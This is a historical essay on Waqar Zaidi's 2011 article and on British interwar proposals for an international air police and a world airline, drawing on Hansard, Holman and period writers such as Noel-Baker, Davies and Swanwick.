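# Waqar Zaidi's 2011 article on British proposals for an international air police

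## The article and the fear of bombing between the wars

*Aviation Will Either Destroy or Save Our Civilization* (2011), subtitled "Proposals for the International Control of Aviation, 1920-45", is an article by the historian Waqar H. Zaidi in the *Journal of Contemporary History*, volume 46, number 1, pages 150 to 178. It is about the British liberal internationalists of those years, who believed that law, trade and international organizations could bring peace between states. They saw aviation as both the main threat to civilization and a means of ordering the world, and they wanted to remove it from national governments' control. They proposed an international air police to stop aggressors and an international body to regulate or own the airlines.

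This account was written without reading the article itself. It draws on Zaidi's 2021 book, which shares material with the article, a study of the same proposals by the historian Brett Holman, parliamentary records and newspapers of the period, and what other scholars say about the article.

### Zaidi and the later book

Zaidi studied physics as an undergraduate at Oxford, then took a master's degree and a doctorate in the history of science, technology and medicine at Imperial College London. According to his staff page, *Dr. Waqar Zaidi*, he is now an associate professor of history at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan and chairs its department of humanities and social sciences. He is also a research affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization that began at Oxford. He has written on the air police since at least 2007.

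The doctoral project became a book, *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021), which won the 2022 Turriano Prize for the history of technology. In the acknowledgements, Zaidi writes that "elements" of four of its seven chapters had appeared in the 2011 article. Chapter 2 covers the 1920s, when internationalists in Britain reworked the ideas of disarmament and collective security. *The Shape of Things to Come* (Zaidi, 2021) summarizes chapter 3 as showing that British thinking became more radical in the early 1930s and stayed so until the Second World War. Chapters 4 and 5 cover the wartime plans, first for an air force and then for civil aviation. The book is therefore a good guide to the article's subjects, but a poor one to its wording or conclusions, since Zaidi had ten years to change both.

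Zaidi's book *Technological Internationalism and World Order* extends the article's subject to the United States and atomic energy. After August 1945, internationalists in Britain and the United States turned from the airplane to the atomic bomb and proposed that the United Nations control atomic research, raw materials and weapons. In the introduction, Zaidi argues that this campaign built on earlier ideas about the airplane and bombing, whereas historians have generally treated it as the work of scientists reacting to the bomb. He uses "technological internationalism" to mean what the aviation and atomic campaigns had in common, a liberal internationalism combined with faith in modern machines and experts.

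### A League without forces

Most of the British plans would have given the airplanes to the League of Nations, founded in 1920. Its supporters hoped it would provide collective security, in which all members act together against any state that attacks one of them, but it had no forces for this. Delegates at the Paris peace talks of 1919 discussed giving the League a military arm, but nothing came of the idea, as Holman (2010) recounts in *World police for world peace*. The Covenant, the League's founding treaty, allowed members to take joint military action, but each decided for itself whether to join in, and they never used the provision.

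An international air force had a precedent of sorts. At the very end of the First World War, Britain, France, Italy and the United States formed an Inter-Allied Independent Force of bomber squadrons, too late for it to see action. In 1922 Lord Robert Cecil, a Conservative politician who had helped to create the League, suggested a looser arrangement in which each member would earmark airplanes, ready to crush anyone who attempted a sudden attack from the air. Two larger diplomatic efforts to strengthen the League, the Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance of 1923 and the Geneva Protocol of 1924, failed. According to Holman, interest in an international air force grew after those failures.

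In September 1931 Japanese troops occupied the city of Mukden and went on to overrun Manchuria, which belonged to China. Both countries were League members. The League sent a commission under Lord Lytton, which reported a year later, by which time Japan had recognized a new government in the territory. Clement Attlee, deputy leader of the Labour Party, told the House of Commons in November 1932 that Manchuria was the "acid test" of the League as a guarantee against attack. Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1932), the official record of the debate, shows him arguing that states would not give up their weapons in exchange for the League's protection if they had just watched a fellow member go without it. France would hold back from disarmament, and Germany would be more likely to rearm. Sir John Simon, the foreign secretary, replied that the British government had helped to set up the commission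 and had promised to hear Japan's comments before judging. His answer was fair on procedure but did not address Attlee's larger point, that relying on commissions made the League slow to act.

### The knock-out blow

Speed mattered because of a theory that the next war would bring a knock-out blow, a sudden air attack on cities that would force a country to surrender within days or weeks. The aviation pioneer Claude Grahame-White and the journalist Harry Harper had set out a version of it in 1916, but according to Holman, Brigadier-General P.R.C. Groves made it popular with a series of articles in *The Times* in March 1922.

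Groves wrote with some authority. He had been director of flying operations at the Air Ministry in 1918, then British air representative at the peace conference and on the League's advisory commission for armaments. He retired in 1922, aged 44, and was soon attacking the Air Ministry in public. In a short biography on Airminded, his website on the history of air power, Holman guesses that Groves had despaired of changing the ministry from inside.

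The theory began from the Western Front, where armies had suffered heavy losses for years without a decisive result. Because airplanes could fly over the armies, theorists of air power concluded that the quickest way to win was to bomb the enemy's civilians until their morale broke and their government gave in. In *The Times* of 21 March 1922, Groves predicted that each side would strike at once at the other's dockyards, arsenals, munitions factories and mobilization centers, and at its great cities, the "nerve ganglia of national moral" ("moral" was then the usual spelling of "morale"). Thousands of bombers would carry high explosive, incendiaries and poison gas. For Britain, the theory meant a mass attack on London and a national collapse, with casualties that might run into the millions.

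Such figures were based on little experience. German raids on Britain during the war had been widespread but not heavy, and aircraft had played only a minor part in deciding its outcome. Groves addressed this directly, writing that past raids were "no guide" to future ones. Perhaps he was right, given how fast airplanes were improving, but his argument also set aside the only evidence for or against the theory and left only extrapolation from the aircraft themselves.

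Other airmen expected something similar, if less decisive. The Spectator (1922) quoted a new book by Sir Frederick Sykes, a former chief of the air staff, in which huge bombers assemble at the declaration of war to attack centers of population, arsenals, harbors and railways. But Sykes still had the armies marching to the front and the fleet putting to sea, each with its own aircraft, so the bombing would not necessarily end the war.

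Groves wanted Britain to arm. The Auckland Star's cable summary of the last article in the series, *Britain's Air Policy* (1922), lists first among its aims a striking air force for home defense, built as quickly and cheaply as possible. Groves also wanted the state to pay grants to civil aviation, so that most of its aircraft and crews would be available when war broke out. Holman interprets the grants as Groves's way to avoid an expensive enlargement of the Royal Air Force (RAF), which was very small compared with the French air force. Groves assumed that airliners could be turned into bombers, and internationalists later used the same assumption to argue that no country should have sole control of its airliners.

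Yet Groves supported action through the League as well as national armament. As a British representative, he had suggested a scheme much like Cecil's to the League's first Assembly in 1920, and in September 1922 he called Cecil's version the "most promising" suggestion yet from any League member. He later blamed the League's weakness on the failure of his own proposal.

### Baldwin's speech

Stanley Baldwin gave the theory its most famous statement on 10 November 1932, ten years after Groves's articles, in the debate in which Attlee spoke about Manchuria. It was the eve of Armistice Day, and a world disarmament conference was under way at Geneva. Labour had moved that Britain support an "immediate, universal, and substantial reduction of armaments", and Baldwin spoke last for the government. He had been prime minister twice, though he was not at the time, and he led the Conservatives, by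 far the largest party in the governing coalition. He had also spent most of a decade on the Committee of Imperial Defence, the government's advisory body on military planning.

Baldwin told the House that nothing did more to spread fear through the world than the fear of the air. In the next war, he said, bombers could hit any town within reach of an airfield in the first five minutes, and no power on earth could protect the man in the street: "The bomber will always get through." He supported this with a rough calculation. Bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of a single large town would have to watch tens or hundreds of cubic miles of sky, much of it perhaps full of cloud and fog. No country could put up enough fighters to have much chance of finding the attackers. He concluded that the only defense was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy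 killed one's own. His calculation was reasonable for 1932, when fighter pilots had to find bombers without radar.

In the rest of the speech, which is less well known, Baldwin rejected the remedies then under discussion at Geneva. He argued that if governments limited the size of airplanes, scientists would set about making a powerful bomb the size of a walnut. A ban on bombing civilians could not last while munitions factories stood in populated areas and could be reached only by bombing. A ban on all bombing would not survive a real war, because a man with his back to the wall will use whatever weapon he has. Baldwin reminded members how quickly Britain had started using gas and bombing towns after the enemy did. He thought abolishing flight would work, but said that mankind had never given up an invention.

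The only possibility left was to abolish air forces. According to Hansard, Baldwin said he was "firmly convinced" that the whole world ought to do this, if it were possible. But civil aviation would remain, and its aircraft could be used as bombers. He said the countries with air forces, together with Germany, which the peace treaty had forbidden to have one, should therefore concentrate on whether they could control civil aviation well enough to make such disarmament feasible.

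Holman points out that this passage has been forgotten while the line about the bomber has become famous, and he describes it as advocating international control, "if not very hopefully". Baldwin's doubts are clearer in the record than his support. Holman quotes the phrase about abolishing air forces and controlling civil aviation internationally as Baldwin's, but Baldwin was summarizing some recent newspaper paragraphs. He went on to complain that nobody quite knew what "international control" meant and that no one had ever investigated it. He asked for an inquiry and warned that it would take a long time. Still, it was remarkable for the leader of the Conservative Party to say even this much, and on 17 November the government followed up by proposing a thorough examination of whether effective international control was practicable. When Baldwin recalled the proposal in the Commons the following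 March, he attached the condition that control must not hamper the fullest development of aviation (Hansard, 1933).

Labour's motion failed by 402 votes to 44. The House then passed the government's version, which approved in general terms of disarmament by international agreement and did not mention airplanes or airlines.

### Arms, disarmament or international control

People who accepted the theory of the knock-out blow had broadly three options, and speakers argued for each in that debate. One was to match rival air forces. Groves and other writers, most of them conservatives, wanted an RAF as large as the strongest air force within striking distance of Britain. Captain Guest, a government supporter, raised the same concern in the Commons, warning that Britain had never finished even the modest air program of 1922-23 and would be disarming from a position of weakness. But if the bomber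 always got through, parity could not protect Britain. A bigger air force would only allow it to retaliate, and the threat of retaliation might or might not deter an attack.

The left preferred disarmament, and George Lansbury, Labour's leader, called that night for total and immediate disarmament. But a country that scrapped its bombers would still have its airliners, and Baldwin's objection applied because a government in danger of defeat would use whatever it had.

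The remaining course was to put aviation under international control. Attlee called internationalizing civil aviation the most fruitful suggestion anyone had made, and acknowledged that every state would have to give up some of its sovereignty. Without restraint on air warfare, he said, "civilisation will be wiped out". Baldwin, speaking from the other side of the House late in the evening, used nearly the same words. They agreed about the danger but disagreed about how much a government should give up to avoid it.

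In practice these positions overlapped. Lansbury wanted total disarmament and international civil aviation, and thought that any weapons left in the world should belong to a single international authority. In March 1937 the Federation of Progressive Societies and Individuals petitioned Parliament to reopen the Geneva talks and prepare for international ownership of civil aviation. The petition, as recorded in Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1937), presented this as "paving the way for complete air disarmament".

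International control combined two proposals. One was the air police, a force under the League or a similar body that would act against aggressors. It went beyond ordinary collective security, because governments would hand over command of some or all of their military aircraft instead of promising to lend them in an emergency. The other was the internationalization of civil aviation, through international regulation or ownership of airlines, airliners and airfields. Zaidi (2021), in *Technological Internationalism*, a short essay on the book, describes the form common around the time of the Geneva conference: states would surrender their bombers and large airliners to the League, which would run an air force and an airline, and would keep only light aircraft. A campaigner could support one proposal without the other, as the petitioners of 1937 did. Most plans of the 1930s joined them, because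 a government that still had airliners could turn them into bombers, and an international airline would need protection against governments seizing its planes.

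## How an air police and a world airline were meant to work

### Airliners as bombers

Any plan to abolish air forces had to deal with convertibility, the possibility of turning civil aircraft into bombers. Airliners would make poor bombers, but once countries had disbanded their air forces no better ones would exist, and an attacker would gain a great deal by being first in the air. Helena Swanwick, a pacifist who had once led the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom in Britain, described this danger in *Frankenstein and His Monster* (1934). She also warned that if governments merged their airlines but kept their air forces, those air forces would threaten other countries even more than before. She concluded that governments had to abolish military aviation and internationalize civil aviation together, step by step.

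The danger grew as airliners improved. The crowd psychologist William McDougall wrote in *The Conquest of War* (1927) that fighting planes flew at more than 200 miles an hour and ordinary commercial planes at barely 100. The Spectator (17 August 1934) cited the aircraft designer Anthony Fokker's F36, an airliner that flew at nearly 200 miles an hour and could carry about two tons of bombs.

McDougall at first wanted to ban commercial flying, partly because of convertibility and partly because he thought airplanes would help smugglers and spoil the countryside. By 1927 he had settled for limiting all commercial planes to 100 miles an hour, because experts had assured him that nobody could convert such a slow plane into a fast one. By 1934 that limit would have halved the speed of the newest airliners. It also mainly addressed the risk that airliners might fight the air police, since a slow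 plane could still bomb a city if the police did not reach it in time.

Most later campaigners relied on international control of the airlines instead, backed by an air police. A letter in The Spectator of 1 June 1934 suggested doing this in stages. Countries would abolish bombers and internationalize transport aviation within two years, keeping small forces of short-range fighters in the meantime. *Winged Keepers of the Peace* (1935), a book review in The Spectator, describes a plan for a single force that would run all of Europe's air services and patrol its frontiers.

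### From borrowed squadrons to a standing force

Cecil's 1922 scheme for earmarked airplanes left every squadron under national command. In 1927 Philip Noel-Baker, a London professor of international relations, kept the national contingents but added "skeleton bases and depôts" for foreign air units that came to help a threatened country. Holman sees this as a step toward an organization with its own airfields and staff.

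In the same year, McDougall made perhaps the first detailed proposal for a single international force. He thought promises to lend national forces were worthless, because the public might refuse to fight. The threat of a general strike had already stopped the British government from helping Poland against the Bolsheviks. If governments did keep their promises, they would stop a war between two countries by bringing in many more. A standing international army would avoid both problems, but McDougall thought it would need a million men or more and would itself be a danger. Airplanes appealed to him because a small body of experts, whom he compared to the staff of Scotland Yard, could use them to apply overwhelming force very quickly.

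McDougall put the International Court of Justice in command of the air police. A country with a grievance would state its case and wait, say, three months while the Court investigated. If either side attacked during that time, the Court would send the air police against it. If the threatened country turned out to be at fault and would not make amends, the Court would withdraw its protection. The police would begin with a show of force, then drop a few bombs on military depots, then destroy government buildings and finally, if nothing else had worked, a capital city. Squadrons would not have to act against their own country.

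He called it "purely fanciful" to worry that such a force might rebel and hold the world to ransom, since it could not occupy territory and depended on civilians at its bases. But he also believed that any nation would submit if its capital were threatened with bombing. If so, rebellious airmen could make the same threat without occupying anything, at least until their fuel ran out.

David Davies, a Welsh philanthropist and former Liberal MP who became Lord Davies in 1932, wrote the standard text on the subject, *The Problem of the Twentieth Century* (1930). Holman lists five principles from it. The force had to be stronger than any possible enemy, including countries outside the League such as the United States and the Soviet Union. It could not intervene in a member's domestic affairs. It would protect only the members that contributed to it. The League would have sole command. The force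 would include armies and navies as well as aircraft, so that no country would have to give up a large navy while another kept a large army.

Davies considered three ways to build such a force, as Lawry (2022) recounts in *Solving the 'Problem' of the Twentieth Century*. Members could lend contingents in a crisis, or the League could keep permanent forces. Davies preferred a mixture of the two, in which a permanent force would act at once and national contingents would reinforce it. In peacetime the contingents would keep order at home. They would be too weak to attack another state or overpower the permanent force. A "high constable" would command from headquarters in Palestine, under an executive committee of great powers and rotating smaller states. A tribunal would hear disputes, including claims to change frontiers.

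Lawry thinks keeping the arsenal in Palestine, which already suffered from political violence, would have been disastrous. The demand for superior strength was also a problem, because if the strongest countries stayed out, the others would have to pay for a force able to defeat them.

In 1930 Davies did not think aircraft were ready to do most of the work of an international police. By 1934 he was writing that a nation with mastery of the air could easily kill everyone in a hostile country, and the New Commonwealth, the society he had founded to campaign for an international police, was concentrating on its air arm. On 11 April 1934 he asked the House of Lords to consider an international air police, starting with Europe because bombers could fly only some hundreds of miles. According to Hansard (1934), he said the one sure defense was to convince an aggressor that it would face "an overwhelming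 reprisal by a superior force" under international control. Holman, however, describes Davies as rejecting reprisal bombing as a deterrent. Perhaps Davies objected only to reprisals by national air forces.

Lord Ponsonby, who led the Labour peers, replied with practical questions. He asked who would supply the weapons and where the headquarters would be, since "an air force cannot have its headquarters in the air". He imagined a Czechoslovak general, a Dutch admiral and a Portuguese air marshal in command, because commanders from the great powers would seem to be defending the status quo. Most of all, he wanted to know who would order the force to act. Davies pointed out that the French Foreign Legion recruited from every country in Europe, and suggested licensing arms firms to sell only to the international authority. He left most of the other details to experts.

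### Noel-Baker's plan of 1934

Noel-Baker answered more of these questions later that year in *Challenge to Death*, a collection of antiwar essays with a foreword by Cecil. The contributors included Vera Brittain, J.B. Priestley and Rebecca West, and *A Symposium Against War* (1934), a review in The Spectator, called them "a really outstanding collection of writers". Holman considers Noel-Baker's plan perhaps the most influential of the decade. It was more modest than Davies's and similar to one recommended in the Lords debate by a viscount on the cross benches, evidently Cecil. Countries would abolish their air forces, and a small international air force would deal with any government that misused its airliners.

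The League would recruit, equip and pay the whole force, whose members would owe allegiance only to the League. It would recruit them from all over Europe, probably by national quotas, and offer salaries and pensions good enough to attract able men. Since no great power would trust an officer from a rival, the chief of staff would come from a smaller country, perhaps Sweden or the Netherlands.

The bases would also be in smaller countries, so that no powerful government could seize the League's aircraft and use them against a weaker state. Noel-Baker suggested Sweden and Spain, and perhaps Austria, Switzerland and Greece. But a small country could find it hard to protect a base from its neighbors or from its own upheavals. Within four years Spain was fighting a civil war and Germany had annexed Austria. Noel-Baker expected attacks on the bases, and wanted bombproof and gasproof underground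 hangars, large reserves of fuel and ammunition, anti-aircraft guns and searchlights. Mobile ground crews would let squadrons move around Europe. The League would buy its aircraft from manufacturers in many parts of the world, so that an aggressor could not destroy all its suppliers.

He thought that 1,000 aircraft would be enough for Europe at first, at a cost of no more than £20 million a year, or £20,000 for each aircraft. He put the total at a fifth of what Europe was spending on national air forces, which implies that governments were spending about £100 million and would save about £80 million if they abolished them. Members would share the cost by the formula the League used for its own budget. Davies had told the Lords that Europe's 23 smaller nations contributed 306 units to that budget and the four great powers 323. On those figures, the smaller nations would have paid almost half,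 about £9.7 million a year.

In peacetime, detachments at airfields across Europe would watch for signs that anyone was converting airliners. In a crisis the police could monitor troop movements, fly in observers and negotiators, or enforce a demilitarized zone. Noel-Baker hoped that their presence alone would prevent a war.

If an attack came anyway, the police would fight it with interceptors, fast fighters for shooting down bombers. They would have no bombers themselves, because Noel-Baker thought that bombing cities would only embitter the aggressor's people. He agreed with most of his contemporaries that fighters could not stop bombers, but he assumed that countries would have disbanded their air forces, so the police would meet only converted airliners, which were much inferior to their own aircraft.

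This assumption solved only part of the problem, because Baldwin had argued in 1932 that fighters would not find the bombers in so much sky, and faster fighters would have the same difficulty. Noel-Baker's other answer, which he called the police's "strongest weapon", was to destroy the airfields from which the attack had come. That might stop a second raid, but only after the first had taken place.

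If the aggressor kept bombing despite warnings, the League would mobilize other countries' civil aircraft and bomb the aggressor's cities until the attacks stopped. The police would escort these improvised bombers. Noel-Baker called this "a desperate measure" and doubted that the League would ever need it. Even so, his plan allowed the League to convert airliners into bombers, which he had designed the police to prevent.

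### World Airways

Jonathan Griffin, the editor of *Essential News*, was secretary of a committee that worked out how an international airline might operate. He summarized the committee's scheme in a 1935 book. The transport ministers of the countries at the Geneva disarmament conference would form an International Directorate of Aviation. Under it, a corporation called World Airways would own all civil aircraft and airfields, along with their spare parts and ground equipment. No more than 10 percent of its staff could come from any one country, so a government that seized the local planes would have few of its own citizens on the staff to help it. According to Swanwick, some planners went further and wanted most of those who flew domestic routes to be foreigners. She thought this nearly impossible and suggested international licenses for all pilots and aircraft.

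The public would buy shares in World Airways at post offices, much as people bought war bonds. The corporation could not insure its property against war, so a war anywhere might cost shareholders money. The committee hoped this would give ordinary people a reason to oppose even distant wars. The idea was clever, but losing the price of a few shares would probably have mattered little to anyone who already expected London to be bombed. Swanwick mentions proposals to limit how much stock one government or individual could hold. A French proposal relied instead on subscriptions and annual subsidies from governments.

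World Airways would fly the main routes, and the directorate could let private companies run lesser ones. Governments could not subsidize any other airline, which would make it harder to build up a reserve of bombers under the guise of commercial aviation. In a crisis, the corporation could withdraw its services from the countries involved. Swanwick thought the loss of travel and trade would be enough punishment.

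Under the Griffin committee's plan, the conference's signatories, including members of the League Council but not countries at war, could also vote by a two-thirds majority to use the world's civil aircraft against a country they had declared guilty of aggression. The airline would then serve as an improvised air police. Griffin believed that the world needed either international ownership of civil aviation or a powerful international air force, and that the more it had of one, the less it would need of the other. But Swanwick writes that in all the plans under discussion, the airline's staff would be exempt from military service of any kind. If that applied to World Airways, it is unclear who would have flown its planes in military action.

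### Charlton and the dispute over bombing

By 1937 it was clear that neither Germany nor Italy would join an air police. L.E.O. Charlton, a socialist and former RAF air commodore, therefore planned for a world that still had national air forces. In *The Menace of the Clouds* (1937) he proposed a force one third stronger than the largest of them, or some 3,000 aircraft, implying that the largest had about 2,250. At Noel-Baker's figure of £20,000 per aircraft, Charlton's force would have cost £60 million a year, on top of what countries were spending on their own air forces. It would also have needed another 400 aircraft for every 300 that the strongest country added.

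Charlton chose Tunis for the main base because it was within bomber range of most potential aggressors. He wanted men of different nationalities in every unit because he thought this was the only way to create an international spirit. Squadron Leader R.E.G. Fulljames preferred separate national contingents, which would take less sovereignty from governments and so were more likely to be accepted.

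Campaigners disagreed most seriously about what the police should do in a war. Philip Mumford, another former RAF officer, wrote in 1936 that some people wanted only interceptors, to stop raids by misused airliners, while others wanted a force that could counterattack in defense of the League. Mumford ruled out attacks on civilians as inhumane, but he favored counterattacks on military targets because he thought an interceptor force would end up making them anyway. Noel-Baker's intention to destroy airfields suggests that Mumford was right.

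Charlton did not. He ended his book with a story in which Italy attacks Egypt and an "International Strategic Reserve" responds with what is in effect its own knock-out blow, bombing Italian ports and dams. Italian civilians panic, the war ends, and universal peace eventually follows. Holman suggests that Mumford and Charlton, who had both served in the First World War and in Iraq, perhaps understood air power more realistically than Noel-Baker and Griffin did. That seems fair about the pressure to attack, but Charlton's quick victory was as speculative as anything in Noel-Baker's plan, and bombing alone did not bring victory in the Second World War.

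### Objections and replies

J.M. Spaight, a jurist and civil servant at the Air Ministry, argued against the campaigners that the League would have to become a superstate, with at least Europe as a federation, before it could have an air force. He thought the failure of the treaties of 1923 and 1924 had shown that no nation would let the League decide for it whether to go to war. For the present he preferred regional pacts like Locarno, under which Britain, France and Germany had promised to defend the Franco-German frontier. Countries would use aircraft to keep such promises, so the pacts already organized international air power indirectly.

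Davies replied that League members had already given up the right to go to war except under certain conditions, so an air police would take no further rights from them. McDougall had called the superstate a "bogey", arguing that nations would lose only the liberty to attack one another and that a court that decided particular cases was very different from a world parliament. Griffin did not believe anyone could build the world bureaucracy people feared.

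These are good answers to the fear of a superstate, but they do not fully answer Spaight's point about who would decide. A government can renounce aggression and still refuse to let foreigners choose when to use force in its name. Hansard records Ponsonby arguing similarly in the Lords that each member of the League Council would judge an aggressor as a friend or an economic rival. The government's spokesman recalled that in 1918 the Allies had agreed on a joint reserve of six British and twelve French divisions, which the British and French commanders then refused to supply. They refused even though their countries were allies in the middle of a war. A standing force would already have had its aircraft, so it would have avoided that kind of refusal, but someone would still have had to order it to act.

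Swanwick objected to treating bombing as a way to enforce law. In *New Wars for Old* (1934), which she subtitled a reply to Davies and others, she was amazed that a "mild-mannered pacifist" could speak of air bombardment as a "technical means" of carrying out a decision. She also doubted that an air police would work, because a knock-out blow would come without warning and the police could do little afterward except devastate the aggressor's country. A government that expected the League to rule against it might even attack sooner. In *Frankenstein and His Monster* she added that the United States and the Soviet Union both opposed military sanctions, so demanding an air police could keep them, and Japan as well, out of an agreement to abolish air forces.

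The peace campaigner Norman Angell answered her in the magazine *Time and Tide*. He agreed that non-resistance would be the best policy, but argued that nations would insist on defending themselves and that it was better for them to pool their forces than use them separately. In *Pooled Security* (1934), Swanwick replied that what governments called defense often meant keeping or gaining advantages over others. League members had already promised to act together against aggressors, yet had done nothing when Poland raided Vilna, Italy bombarded Corfu or France invaded the Ruhr. She expected the powers to use a League force just as selectively, to help their allies.

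Swanwick's objections in *Pooled Security* rest largely on the League's record, although Holman calls her an absolute pacifist who opposed all use of force in international relations on moral grounds. She also thought an international corps of aviators might be useful as "true police" once countries had abolished military aviation and internationalized their airlines. The corps would find breaches of the rules and bring the culprits to judgment, which is much the same work Noel-Baker wanted his force to do in peacetime. They disagreed mainly over reprisals against civilians, which Swanwick said people "grossly miscalled policing".

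Tom Wintringham, a communist journalist who had been an engine fitter in the Royal Flying Corps, questioned whose interests the police would serve. In a 1935 book he mocked the belief in a benevolent international police as "slightly ludicrous suburbanism". He wrote that this view was natural for residents of Hampstead Garden Suburb, but that workers had reason to see the police differently. He also thought the campaign distracted the left from revolution. In *War From The Air* (1934) he quoted Baldwin's warning that no power on earth could protect people from bombing, and replied that the revolutionary workers' movement could. He later argued that workers need not fear aircraft because they built and maintained them, but this would have given workers in London little reassurance if mechanics in the attacking country kept working.

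Wintringham's question about the police was harder to dismiss. McDougall had wanted his force to protect civilization from "barbaric hordes" as well as from aggressors, but did not explain who would decide which people were barbaric. He answered fears of abuse by saying that all police power carries some risk, and that an international force would at least act with the whole world watching. H.N. Brailsford, another left-wing journalist, favored an international police, but only after a world federation of socialist states had replaced the existing order. He feared "a stifling international despotism" under the League as it was. Charlton was also a socialist, but he thought the knock-out blow was the greatest danger facing the working class and was unwilling to wait for a federation before trying to prevent it.

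## Why the idea appealed to liberals

Swanwick could not understand how a mild-mannered pacifist could speak of bombing as a technical means. Zaidi addresses a similar puzzle in his 2021 book. Liberal internationalism explains why its supporters wanted to strengthen the League, but he thinks it does not fully explain why they wanted international bodies that could suppress threats to peace by force, or why they expected so much from machines.

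### Experts and machines

In *Controlling Scientific War*, the second chapter of his 2021 book, Zaidi argues that during the 1920s internationalists such as Noel-Baker and Davies came to see armaments as products of modern science. In their view, disarmament was therefore a technical job for people who understood weapons or international relations, and it needed a powerful international organization to supervise it. Noel-Baker was himself a professor of international relations. In the book's introduction, Zaidi writes that internationalists promoted themselves as experts with scientific solutions. They could point to the League's existing specialist bodies, such as the International Labour Office, and an aviation authority would be one more.

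H.G. Wells took this faith in experts furthest. In his 1933 novel *The Shape of Things to Come*, as Holman summarizes it, airmen rebuild civilization after a catastrophic war, and the body that runs the world's transport becomes a benevolent but authoritarian Air Dictatorship.

Zaidi also describes a common belief that the telegraph, radio and diesel-powered ships were spreading peaceful relations through trade and communication. Internationalists expected airlines to do the same, which helps explain why some of them wanted a world airline for its own sake, not only to stop governments from turning airliners into bombers.

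### Bombing as police work

Liberals had the same confidence in weapons. Zaidi describes liberal states' reliance on advanced weapons instead of mass armies as "liberal militarism", a term he takes from the historian David Edgerton. Its supporters believed that using such weapons abroad would avoid casualties and protect democracy at home from militarism. They wanted civilians to control the weapons, but were prepared to use them against civilians as well as soldiers. McDougall's small corps of airmen fits this description closely, but Noel-Baker's force of interceptors fits it less well.

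Few British people opposed all use of force, according to *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, a study of the lobby groups for the navy and the air force. Most supporters of the League of Nations could therefore accept an air police without abandoning their principles. This challenges a familiar division between peace campaigners and militarists. Zaidi cites the historian Martin Ceadel, who counted the League of Nations Union, the main British society supporting the League, as part of the peace movement and called militarists the movement's "ideological adversaries".

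Liberal supporters of an air police still had to explain why bombing a country was not war. According to Zaidi, they compared the world to a single country, where courts settle disputes and police enforce the law. This analogy, along with contrasts between civilization and barbarism, let them describe an air attack as a legal police action. The Air League of the British Empire, which lobbied for air power, rejected the comparison. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* records its argument that an air police would be "a plain military force armed with weapons of immense power". The Air League had its own reasons for saying so, but its objection had merit, since bombing an accused country's capital, as McDougall's police would have done, is very different from arresting a suspect.

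### Air control in the colonies

The analogy with policing seemed less strange in Britain because the RAF already used bombers to keep order in parts of the empire, a practice called air control. Zaidi writes that most observers thought aircraft had policed vast territories cheaply and effectively. He argues that internationalists hoped to apply these colonial lessons in Europe.

Attlee made a more direct proposal in *An International Police Force*, a 1934 pamphlet for the New Commonwealth. He suggested that the air police could take over air control, which the RAF was then carrying out in Iraq and in Waziristan, on India's north-west frontier. Holman quotes him describing the task as "preserving order in unquiet areas on the borders of civilisation". Attlee's wording is close to Zaidi's account because it treats bombing as a way of keeping order and places the people to be bombed at the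 edge of civilization.

The pamphlet is good evidence that Attlee, a leading supporter, connected the two kinds of policing. He thought an air police could do colonial work, but the pamphlet doesn't show that the RAF's record in the colonies had persuaded him to want one. Two years earlier, he had argued for international control of civil aviation by warning that air warfare would wipe out civilization.

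Air control, the RAF's policing of the empire, also gave the British government a reason to keep its bombers. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* describes it as the Air Ministry's main argument at Geneva against abolishing bombing. The Air League called air control "humane and effective" while describing bombing by an air police as the most feared and hated means of war. Noel-Baker remarked that the bomber seemed to change its character when the League of Nations owned it. His criticism was fair, but it left open whether bombing was humane no matter who did it.

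### Enthusiasm or fear

In the third chapter, Zaidi argues that the proposals reflected "a national enthusiasm for aviation" and Britain's strength in the air and in science, and were "not simply a response" to German aviation or fear of bombing. This wording does not rule out fear as one cause, and Zaidi begins the story with the fear of bombing in a short essay on the book.

In 2010, Holman had given fear a larger role than Zaidi did. He argued that the idea of an air police came from two quite different results of the First World War, the popularity of internationalism and the theory of the knock-out blow. The theory convinced many internationalists that diplomacy would be too slow to save cities, so the League would need a force that was always ready.

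Holman also explains why support changed over time. The more people believed in the knock-out blow, the more necessary an air police seemed, but whether it seemed feasible depended on the strength of internationalism and on how much sovereignty governments would give up. On this account, support could fall even as fear rose, if people lost faith in international cooperation.

### When people supported it

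Zaidi is clearly right that German aviation did not start the campaign. Cecil, McDougall, Davies and Noel-Baker had all published their plans before the German government first revealed, in 1935, that it had an air force. This does not count against Holman, however, because Groves's warnings in 1922 were about the much larger French air force.

The idea of an air police is also older than the theory of the knock-out blow. Holman mentions a 1910 novel by J.L.J. Carter, *Peggy the Aeronaut*, in which a newspaper predicts that nations will tire of building rival air fleets and set up an international parliament and police. In Rudyard Kipling's 1912 story "As Easy as A.B.C.", an Aerial Board of Control rules a future world through its monopoly on flight. Grahame-White and Harper did not set out their version of the theory until 1916, so writers could imagine aircraft being used to rule the world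 without expecting a knock-out blow. But these were stories, and during the First World War most people who wanted an international police still thought of armies and navies.

Serious proposals for an air police came after the war. Cecil made his about six months after Groves's articles in *The Times*, which fits Holman's explanation. But the League was then only two years old and aircraft were improving fast, so the dates alone cannot show which of these mattered most.

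Support was greatest in the early 1930s. Holman attributes this to calmer relations in Europe after the Locarno agreements, an economic crisis that held down military spending, and the opportunity that the Geneva conference offered. The League of Nations Union adopted a version of the air police in November 1934, and Labour promised in its 1935 manifesto to propose one to other nations. The French and Spanish governments had also submitted plans at Geneva for an international air force or international civil aviation. These plans suggest that governments did not need British confidence in aviation to reach similar conclusions, though they do not refute Zaidi's claim about national enthusiasm, which concerns Britain.

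The idea's decline in the late 1930s is harder to explain by either fear of bombers or enthusiasm for aircraft. War was becoming more likely, so people had more reason to fear bombers, and there is no obvious sign that the British had lost interest in aircraft. But confidence in the League had collapsed after it failed in one crisis after another. Soon after the Munich conference of 1938, Charlton wrote that an air police might need five to seven years to become efficient. He still wanted one eventually, but he now thought Britain had to rearm at once.

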